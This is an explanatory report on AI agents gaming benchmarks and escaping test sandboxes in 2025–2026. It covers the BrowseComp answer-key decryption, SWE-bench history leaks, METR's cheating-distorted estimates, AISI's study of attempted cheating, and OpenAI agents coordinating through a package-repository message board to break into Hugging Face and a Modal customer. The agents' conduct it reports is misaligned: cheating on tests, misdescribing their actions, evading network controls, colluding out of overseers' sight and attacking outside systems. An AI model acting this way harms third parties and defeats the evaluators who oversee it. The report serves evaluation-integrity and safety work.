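# Sandbox escapes and benchmark gaming by AI agents, 2025–2026, and what they show about evaluation integrity

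## How AI agents are tested and what makes a score trustworthy

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps on its own. AI developers and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test agents to learn what they can do and what safeguards they need. In 2025 and 2026, testers reported that some agents passed tests without showing the skill being tested, and that others reached computers they were not supposed to access. The most serious case was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

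### One task from prompt to score

The hacking test in the Hugging Face case was ExploitGym, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks built from real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each is a capture-the-flag exercise, which an agent passes by retrieving a secret string, the flag, from a target system.

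At the start of a run, the agent gets the source code of the flawed program, the compiled program with its launch settings, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. The input does little more than show that the flaw exists. The agent must turn it into an attack that runs code on the target with privileges the agent should not have. The target is on a separate system, which the agent can probe repeatedly and reset to a clean state. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task.

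The flag is different for each target environment, and no legitimate request can reach it, so an agent that submits the right flag has probably broken in. But it may have used an easier flaw than the intended one or copied a published attack. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if the agent submits the flag and a second AI agent, after reading the record of the run, judges that the first agent exploited the intended flaw. In May 2026, with the target software's standard defences turned off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 120.

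An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a budget, and runs it on a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two together. The harness can matter a great deal. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

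The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that it should not leave during the test. A separate set of rules, the network boundary, determines what traffic may pass in or out. In the research environment that OpenAI used before the incident, each run had its own container with a command line and other tools, and OpenAI set the network rules independently. Some tasks ran with no internet access. Others needed software packages, which agents fetched from an internal service so that they would not have to contact public sites. Such a service is a deliberate opening in the network boundary, so the boundary is only as secure as the software that controls that opening.

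An agent that stays inside its sandbox can still act against outsiders if it has internet access. In the tests that AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes, virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had deliberately left the open internet available. No agent broke out of the sandbox, but in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's investigation has not identified any real-world harm from these actions.

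The scorer is the program or model that decides whether the agent has passed. A program that compares two strings is fast, cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it cannot tell how the agent obtained the string. A model that reads the whole run can judge the method, but its verdicts may vary and need checking against human ones. An organisation that runs someone else's benchmark may also omit one of its checks. This appears to have happened in July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, OpenAI had not implemented ExploitGym's check on method, so the right flag alone would have been enough to pass.

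The last part is the transcript, which records the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs and, if the tester keeps it, the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. A transcript is not the same as an outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Transcripts are also long, so testers increasingly use other models to search them. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged about 375 calls to the model per ExploitGym task.

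A single run proves little, since an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore report either the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@*k*) or the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^*k*). Over three independent attempts, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of succeeding every time. For dangerous abilities, pass@*k* is the relevant measure, because an attacker may need only one success. Likewise, if an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping its sandbox on each run, the chance of at least one escape in 5,000 independent runs would be above 99%.

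### Why testers switch the filters off

Companies usually release their models with misuse filters, often classifiers, which are programs that spot and block dangerous activity. If a filter stops an agent halfway through an attack, the test measures the filter rather than the agent's maximum ability. Testers want to know what the model could do without filters, because that determines how good the filters have to be. So OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers, and Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, under access programmes for trusted researchers. AISI, which also has developers' permission to turn the filters off, calls this common practice.

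Testing models without their usual safeguards is risky. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) defends testing without these safeguards, but calls it "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It also says that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models would have blocked the break-ins.

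Without the filters, the remaining protections are the model's own training, any monitoring the tester has set up, and isolation. Training still offers some protection, and the models in Anthropic's three cases had been through safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses in tests. But AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". That seems right, if only because testers remove the filters before release, when nobody yet knows what the model can do, and so have to rely on isolation.

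### Staying inside and scoring honestly

Two questions about a test result are easy to confuse: whether the agent stayed where it should have, and whether the score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Suppose a tester tells an agent to break into a practice server through a particular flaw, not realising that the sandbox has a live internet connection. The agent guesses the password of a stranger's web server, finds nothing useful there, and then breaks into the practice server through the intended flaw. The score is sound, but the tester now has to tell the stranger about the break-in.

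Suppose another tester seals the sandbox perfectly but forgets to delete a setup file containing the flag. The agent opens the file, copies the flag and passes. Nothing has left the sandbox and nobody has been harmed, but the pass isn't evidence that the agent can hack. CAISI discovered that agents had done something similar on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, by finding a solution in a configuration file.

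The stranger's server is a containment failure, meaning that an agent reached systems outside its intended environment, whether it broke a barrier or found none. The forgotten file is a failure of score validity. The two need separate fixes, since fixing the network addresses only the first and improving the task addresses only the second. They often occur together, though, because an agent that leaves its sandbox can sometimes reach the answers the same way.

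Testers define cheating differently, which affects their figures. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, counts only solutions that undermine a measurement by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the tester built it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside a task's scope or rules that aims at a shortcut, including failed attempts. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 4.8% of its logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about attacking known flaws. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. These findings are compatible, since CAISI also saw many more attempts than successes.

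Neither body requires bad intent. CAISI's *Background* argues that a score's validity depends on whether the agent violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The model's understanding matters a good deal for other purposes, such as deciding whether to trust it with real work. Scores can also understate an agent's ability. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

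### Reward hacking, contamination, impossible tasks and evaluation awareness

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score or a training reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a specific flaw. Instead, it sent random data until the server stopped responding under the load. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. This training makes a trick that earns a reward more likely to recur, and the model may then use such tricks when it is tested.

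*Contamination* is an agent's access to a benchmark's answers, through its training data or during the test. GPT-5, for example, searched the web during a Cybench task, found a write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag printed in it. Writing new tasks after a model's release keeps the answers out of its training data, but doesn't stop the agent from looking them up during the test. Scale AI, a testing company cited by CAISI, found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks.

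An *impossible task* is one that no agent can solve in the intended way, usually because of an error in the benchmark or its setup. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive while blocking its internet access. Any pass on such a task is false because an agent can't earn it honestly.

It is hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails every one of many attempts. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The rule is less reliable for this benchmark, because its tasks are at the edge of what models can do and because, as METR notes, even its designers could not always easily tell whether a flaw permits an attack. The 198 is better treated as the maximum number of impossible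 tasks, assuming the successes on the other 700 were genuine.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. During a retrieval test in 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote that someone might have inserted a piece of text "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they suspect they are being tested without a prompt to consider it, or what they do as a result.

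If models do act on a suspicion that they are being tested, the results could be wrong in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, behave badly because it thinks nothing is real, or underperform on purpose. A mistaken belief can also cause harm outside the test. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and for much of their runs the models believed the real companies they were attacking were part of the exercise.

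### Two early cases

The best-known early example of reward hacking is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview model was given a capture-the-flag task whose target was down. The Decoder reported that a configuration error had exposed a control interface for the test's containers, which the model used to launch an altered copy of the target that revealed the flag. A social-media post in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT o1 model 'cheated' on an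 impossible test* says the model broke out of its virtual machine, but The Decoder's account suggests it used access that had been left open by mistake, and OpenAI said the infrastructure had stayed secure. The agents of 2026 are far more capable. In the May ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.5 turned 22 known flaws in the Linux kernel into working attacks, each within two hours.

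## Benchmarks gamed without leaving the sandbox: coding tests and BrowseComp

An agent can often get a score it hasn't earned without leaving its sandbox. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses the term "acquired" contamination for cases where the agent picks up the answer during the test. The paper distinguishes this from gaming the scorer, which changes what the scorer does with an answer but gives the agent no information about the task. Better isolation and careful reading of transcripts help against acquired contamination, while a gamed scorer needs to be redesigned.

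Whether an agent acquires an answer depends on the model, the harness and the network rules of each run, so a benchmark's developers can't rule this out for everyone who uses it.

### METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2025, METR (2025) described reward hacking by new models, such as OpenAI's o3. A year later, the problem had grown so much that METR could not reliably estimate a model's ability.

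METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter software tasks.

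METR runs each agent six times on every task, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs that look like reward hacking. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. In theory the runs should take about a day, but with restarts, repairs and checking the process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

In January 2026, METR also dropped 15 old tasks from its collection and revised 53 others, generally because they were easy to reward-hack, had confusing descriptions, or had errors in their scoring programs (METR, 2026). New tasks brought the total from 170 to 228.

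In results published in June, METR (2026) reported more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than it had detected from any other public model on its ReAct harness, a simple setup in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

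METR thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore applies only to one model on one set of tasks with one set of instructions, and rates from different testers shouldn't be compared as if they measured a fixed trait.

### How to count a cheated run

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 honestly, passes 10 by cheating and fails 30. Its score depends on what the tester does with the 10:

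| Treatment of the 10 cheated runs | Calculation | Score | Honest passes assumed among the 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count as passes | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% | 10 |
| Count as failures | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | 0 |
| Drop | 60 ÷ 90 | 67% | 6.7 |

The last column applies if the tester wants to know how many tasks the agent could have solved honestly. If *q* is the share of the 10 tasks it cheated on that it could have solved honestly, the right score is (60 + 10*q*) ÷ 100. Counting the cheated runs as passes sets *q* to 1, and counting them as failures sets it to 0. Dropping them sets *q* to two thirds, the agent's success rate on the other 90 tasks.

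Dropping the tasks is neutral only if the agent cheats on tasks of average difficulty. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, the dropped tasks are harder than average and the 67% is too high. Counting them as failures can make the score too low, since an agent may cheat on a task that it could easily have done properly. All three scores also assume that the tester caught every cheat. If the tester missed two of the 10 and counted the other eight as failures, the score would be 62%.

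METR usually counts cheated runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The 11.3-hour estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

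In the 100-task example, the choice moves the score by 10 points, so a 24-fold difference needs explaining. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. One can treat the log-odds of success on such a curve, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), as falling by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles.

A few disputed runs on the longest tasks can greatly change an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −0.41 over four doublings of task length, or 0.45 per doubling. They reach zero, which is a 50% chance, after about 3.1 doublings, so the time horizon is 2^3.1, or about 8.5 hours. If counting cheated runs as passes raises the figure for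 16-hour tasks from 40% to 60%, the curve becomes flatter and the time horizon rises to about 50 hours. At 70%, it rises to about 1,250 hours.

When METR dropped the cheated attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only the 11.3-hour estimate falls below that limit, and its interval extends well above it. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

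METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So the cheating made METR rely more on figures from the company whose model it was testing. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review.

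Counting cheated runs as failures is cautious for a leaderboard, since the model gets no credit it hasn't earned. In a test for dangerous abilities, though, overestimating the model is safer than underestimating it, and counting every cheated run as a failure can only lower the estimate. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on how cheated runs are scored.

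METR's later assessments haven't become much simpler. In September METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. In November METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

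### SWE-bench tasks that came with the solution

Answers are especially hard to hide in coding benchmarks, because the easiest way to get realistic tasks is to collect problems that programmers have already solved in public. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) and the project's code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the agent's fix resolves the issue without breaking anything else.

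A software project normally includes its version history, a record of every change to the code. Each benchmark task starts with the project as it was before the fix. But if the setup restores only the visible files to that point, the history still contains all later changes, including the fix. An agent can read it there with ordinary programming tools and without internet access.

In 2025 SWE-bench's maintainers learned that agents were doing this. Their code for removing the later history had missed some of it, and they issued a patch. The leak had gone unnoticed partly because it seemed to affect only more recent models. Older models had the same access but apparently didn't use it.

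The effect on scores is harder to establish than the leak. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which restricting access to later changes reduced measured performance. But an agent that copied a fix might also have been able to write one, so the number of copied fixes may overstate the number of undeserved passes.

In an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max searched the project's history for the later fix and extracted it in 9% of the runs examined. In 57%, the model found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. Cleaning up the history would not have prevented the second kind of copying. Cleaning also may not last if the agent has internet access. During the later stages of training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model, agents whose copies had been cleaned tried to download the history again.

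Cursor also found that a sandbox can reveal that a bug has been fixed, even when it doesn't contain the fix. In one task from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy installed in its sandbox. The benchmark's builders had set up the sandbox after jq's developers fixed the bug, which gave the agent a clue that a solution already existed. A model that realises this has a good reason to look for the solution.

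### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Many companies reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version that OpenAI released in August 2024 after finding that some of the original tasks were impossible or unfair. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI had kept 500. In February 2026 the company abandoned this version too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, both of which concern the tasks themselves and would apply even if no agent looked at the history.

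One problem is that the hidden tests reject some correct solutions. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

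In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool recognise a newer way of labelling data types. Its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task hadn't requested. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one, so models fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

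The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best published result. This ceiling is rough, since OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. But the estimate suggests that by February little room was left for genuine progress.

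The other reason is that models had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI tested this by using GPT-5 to prompt three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the original fix and up to 15 turns to find out what each model had memorized. A second model graded the answers, and for the strongest cases another check made sure that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the description and the fix from a task's ID alone, and Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

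OpenAI's two reasons are connected, because memorization helps most on the faulty tasks. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, ability alone is little help, but a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. One, from the web-development framework Django, has tests that require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

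Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score improved over the previous six months. OpenAI did not break down the gains by task, so we can't tell whether memory accounts for the improvement. Because memory could affect that many points, a lead of a few points on this benchmark is very weak evidence that one model is a better programmer than another.

OpenAI has stronger evidence that models had seen the solutions than of how much this raised their scores, since a model may recite a famous fix that it could have written anyway. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, and the Django example shows how that could happen. Recalling a fix makes the result as misleading a measure of programming ability as cheating would, even though the model breaks no rule.

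OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no complete fix reproduced word for word. An agent with web access can still look up any public fix to a SWE-bench Pro task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, still has a page for the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but labels it "Flawed". For its broader tests, OpenAI has moved towards tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

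### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp tests how well an agent can search the web, using 1,266 questions with short answers that are difficult to find, so testers can't cut off the agent's internet connection as they can in a coding test. The benchmark's creators encrypted the answers so that an agent would not come across them by accident, but Claude Opus 4.6 got hold of them when Anthropic tested it in early 2026.

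According to The Decoder, the model began with a legitimate search, then inferred that the question might come from a test. It went through known benchmarks to identify the test, ruling out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent sub-agents, helper copies with narrower jobs, to search for BrowseComp. BrowseComp's creators had published code that showed how to decrypt the answers. The model's web tool couldn't read the first copy of the encrypted file, so the model found another on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

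Inferring that it was being tested helped the model look for the answer. Once it had identified its question as part of a public benchmark, it could infer that an answer key probably existed and search the web for it, which is the kind of task BrowseComp tests. The encryption would have stopped an agent that only searched for the question's wording, but not one that could identify the benchmark and write a decryption program.

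The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's AI incident database, describes the behaviour as undermining "the integrity of AI evaluation processes". Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions when it rechecked the multi-agent version of the test. It blocked the pages with leaked answers and reran the 11 problems. The model got eight right, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Some of the 11 original solutions may not have involved decryption, because Anthropic flagged any solution it considered unintended.

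Rerunning the problems is a fourth way to count cheated runs, and the best when possible, because it replaces a guess about *q* with a measurement. Here *q* was 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. The scores correspond to 1,099 correct answers before the rerun and 1,096 after. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, the score would have been 85.9%, and if it had dropped them, 86.7%. The 86.7% figure is slightly too high, as expected if the model had looked for leaked answers on harder questions, but 11 problems are far too few to establish that.

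Anthropic handled the single-agent version differently. It found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong instead of rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The other score also fell by 0.24 points, but only because three of the 11 rerun problems happened to come out wrong. The choice made little difference with so few cases. It would matter a great deal for a model that cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a reader comparing the two scores would need to know that Anthropic had used different rules.

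The BrowseComp case is an unusual example of *search-time contamination*, the name Han and colleagues gave in 2025 to cases in which an agent looking for information finds the test question or its answer online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found some contamination in every web-research benchmark it examined. The questions often come from web pages, and the benchmarks' creators then publish them on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where the agents search. Usually the agent types in its question and a copy of the benchmark appears in the results, but Opus 4.6 first had to work out that there was a benchmark to look for.

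Blocking known copies works reasonably well against agents that come across one by accident, but an agent that is looking for the key can try other copies, as Opus 4.6 did when the first file was unreadable. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends using private or freshly generated questions and recording every search and page visit. But as Angulo and colleagues point out, private questions help only until an agent can reach a copy online.

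People also disagree about which results need a warning. Angulo and colleagues asked two outside coders to apply their scheme to published evaluations, and agreement was poor. Two questions fell below the standard of agreement the researchers had set in advance, including whether an evaluation had dealt with acquired answers. Most of the disagreement was about whether a question applied to a document.

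### AISI's search for attempted cheating

AISI used a language model to read the transcripts of AISI's hacking tests and mark any action outside a task's scope or rules. It counts failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and measured how many known cases of cheating it missed. Because the monitor still misses some cases, AISI treats its counts as minimums.

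The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute's study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. They commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, including the machines they were running on, or probed the testing software to see if it would reveal the flag. Some tried several methods in the same run.

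More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. That is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to settle the question. A constant rate of cheating also wouldn't be very reassuring if the attempts became more harmful or harder to spot.

AISI's most extreme example came from a task that a configuration error had accidentally made impossible. Other researchers set up impossible tasks on purpose to see what agents will do. Unable to find the flag, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but leaked no information and did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The model had started with the same aim as an agent that opens a forgotten answer file, but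 it went much further because there was no easy shortcut to find.

AISI tried to detect cheating by asking the models about it, but they didn't consistently admit to what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that this may have been a genuine misunderstanding, so the figure doesn't measure how often models lie. It is still a good reason not to rely on their answers, because a model that misunderstood the rules may give the same reply as one that is hiding what it did.

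The chain of thought was also unreliable. Models often didn't reason about the cheating before doing it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote anything about the action AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

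METR's 2025 findings were more encouraging. When a model needed to reason to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. The two results can both be right. Searching for a published solution takes very little thought, so a model can do it without writing anything revealing. Identifying BrowseComp and decrypting its answers took many steps, which leaves much more evidence for a monitor to detect. If this explanation is right, testers most need to check an agent's actions as well as its reasoning when looking for the simplest forms of cheating.

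AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected them. It worries that catching cheating will get harder as models improve and testers have less time. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly blatant and that OpenAI detected misbehaviour internally and told METR about it, because this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. A sudden drop in bad behaviour would worry METR, because training might have taught the next model to avoid being caught. METR says that a test before release cannot distinguish a model that has stopped misbehaving from one that has learned to hide it, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

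## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In late July 2026 OpenAI began giving METR access of that kind. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. They concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not check OpenAI's own account, so the evidence about May, June and late July comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face separately investigated what happened on its own systems.

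### The way out of the sandbox

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. They got software packages through an internal repository called Artifactory, another company's product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. When an agent asked for a package, the repository downloaded it from the public internet and passed it on. In its first statement about the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

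An agent that could make the package repository, Artifactory, fetch something other than a package had internet access, whatever its own sandbox's network rules. The repository also connected agents that were supposed to be separate, because they all used it and many shared credentials. As METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could see what others were installing before any of them tried to communicate.

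### Warnings from May to July

The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent saved in the repository dates from April 20. On May 8, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task attacked the repository to try to reach the Google Drive files it needed. The attack failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent in training, which lacked a file from a protein database, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It wrote in its chain of thought that this probably wouldn't work.

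By May 13 other agents had found such notes and begun writing their own, using the repository as a message board. The credentials OpenAI had given them allowed them to save files, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw.

On May 26, agents used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. So about six weeks before the July break-in, people at OpenAI had seen both things that made it possible.

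On June 11, OpenAI started training the model that later drove most of the break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. This internal research model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The message board and the route to the internet were still available during its training.

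On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw that let them use their ordinary credentials to gain administrator access to the repository. One of them created an account to keep that access. Over the next eight days, agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the repository's server, and they shared commands, results and credentials on the board.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on June 27, after something scanned the research network for openings. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

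OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. The staff may have taken the scan for normal test activity, since a hacking test will set off hacking alerts. But ExploitGym gives each agent a particular target, and the rest of OpenAI's network was not part of the exercise. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator access that agents had gained the evening before, since OpenAI describes finding it only on July 5.

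Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the repository, and it stopped working. The next day responders found the unauthorised account, the add-ons and changed settings. They took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 OpenAI had rebuilt the repository, removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the agents' route to administrator access and restricted the requests they could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board.

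The leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of communication between agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff had seen the board in late May and again on June 27. The leaders' lack of information may explain why OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, with a rebuilt version of the same service still separating the agents from the internet.

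The repairs had some effect. On July 6, the rebuilt repository rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. But at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the repository came online, an agent got through to a public website.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. June 27 was probably the best chance, because responders could see both the message board and the movement through the network at the same time. But stopping that run would not have been enough, since the agents used a different flaw in July. OpenAI would also have had to stop relying on a shared service with internet access for containment.

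### From the repository to Hugging Face, July 8 to 13

On July 8 the agents got out through the repository again, using another previously unknown flaw. The first page they reached was a public bug tracker for an open-source project. That afternoon they also rebuilt the message board. They now wrote their messages as folder names, which required only the minimal permissions they had for installing packages.

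OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running several different models, in its new ExploitGym experiments. By METR's count, about 1,200 of them used the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Some agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task but took part anyway.

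The board made the runs no longer independent. When one agent discovered something, hundreds of others could read about it and continue from there. This also made scores harder to interpret, because a pass by an agent that has read other agents' notes doesn't measure what it can do alone.

On July 9 two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. When the second tried to contact the internet from there, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it as intended. The agent then got out through the repository, a route that OpenAI had deliberately left open and that the controls didn't cover.

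The same day, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing platform. The application ran CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, and didn't require users to log in. The agent took control of the customer's container, hoping an earlier test had left a solution there. It found nothing helpful, but the agents now had a computer outside OpenAI from which to launch attacks. Modal has confirmed that the platform itself was not affected.

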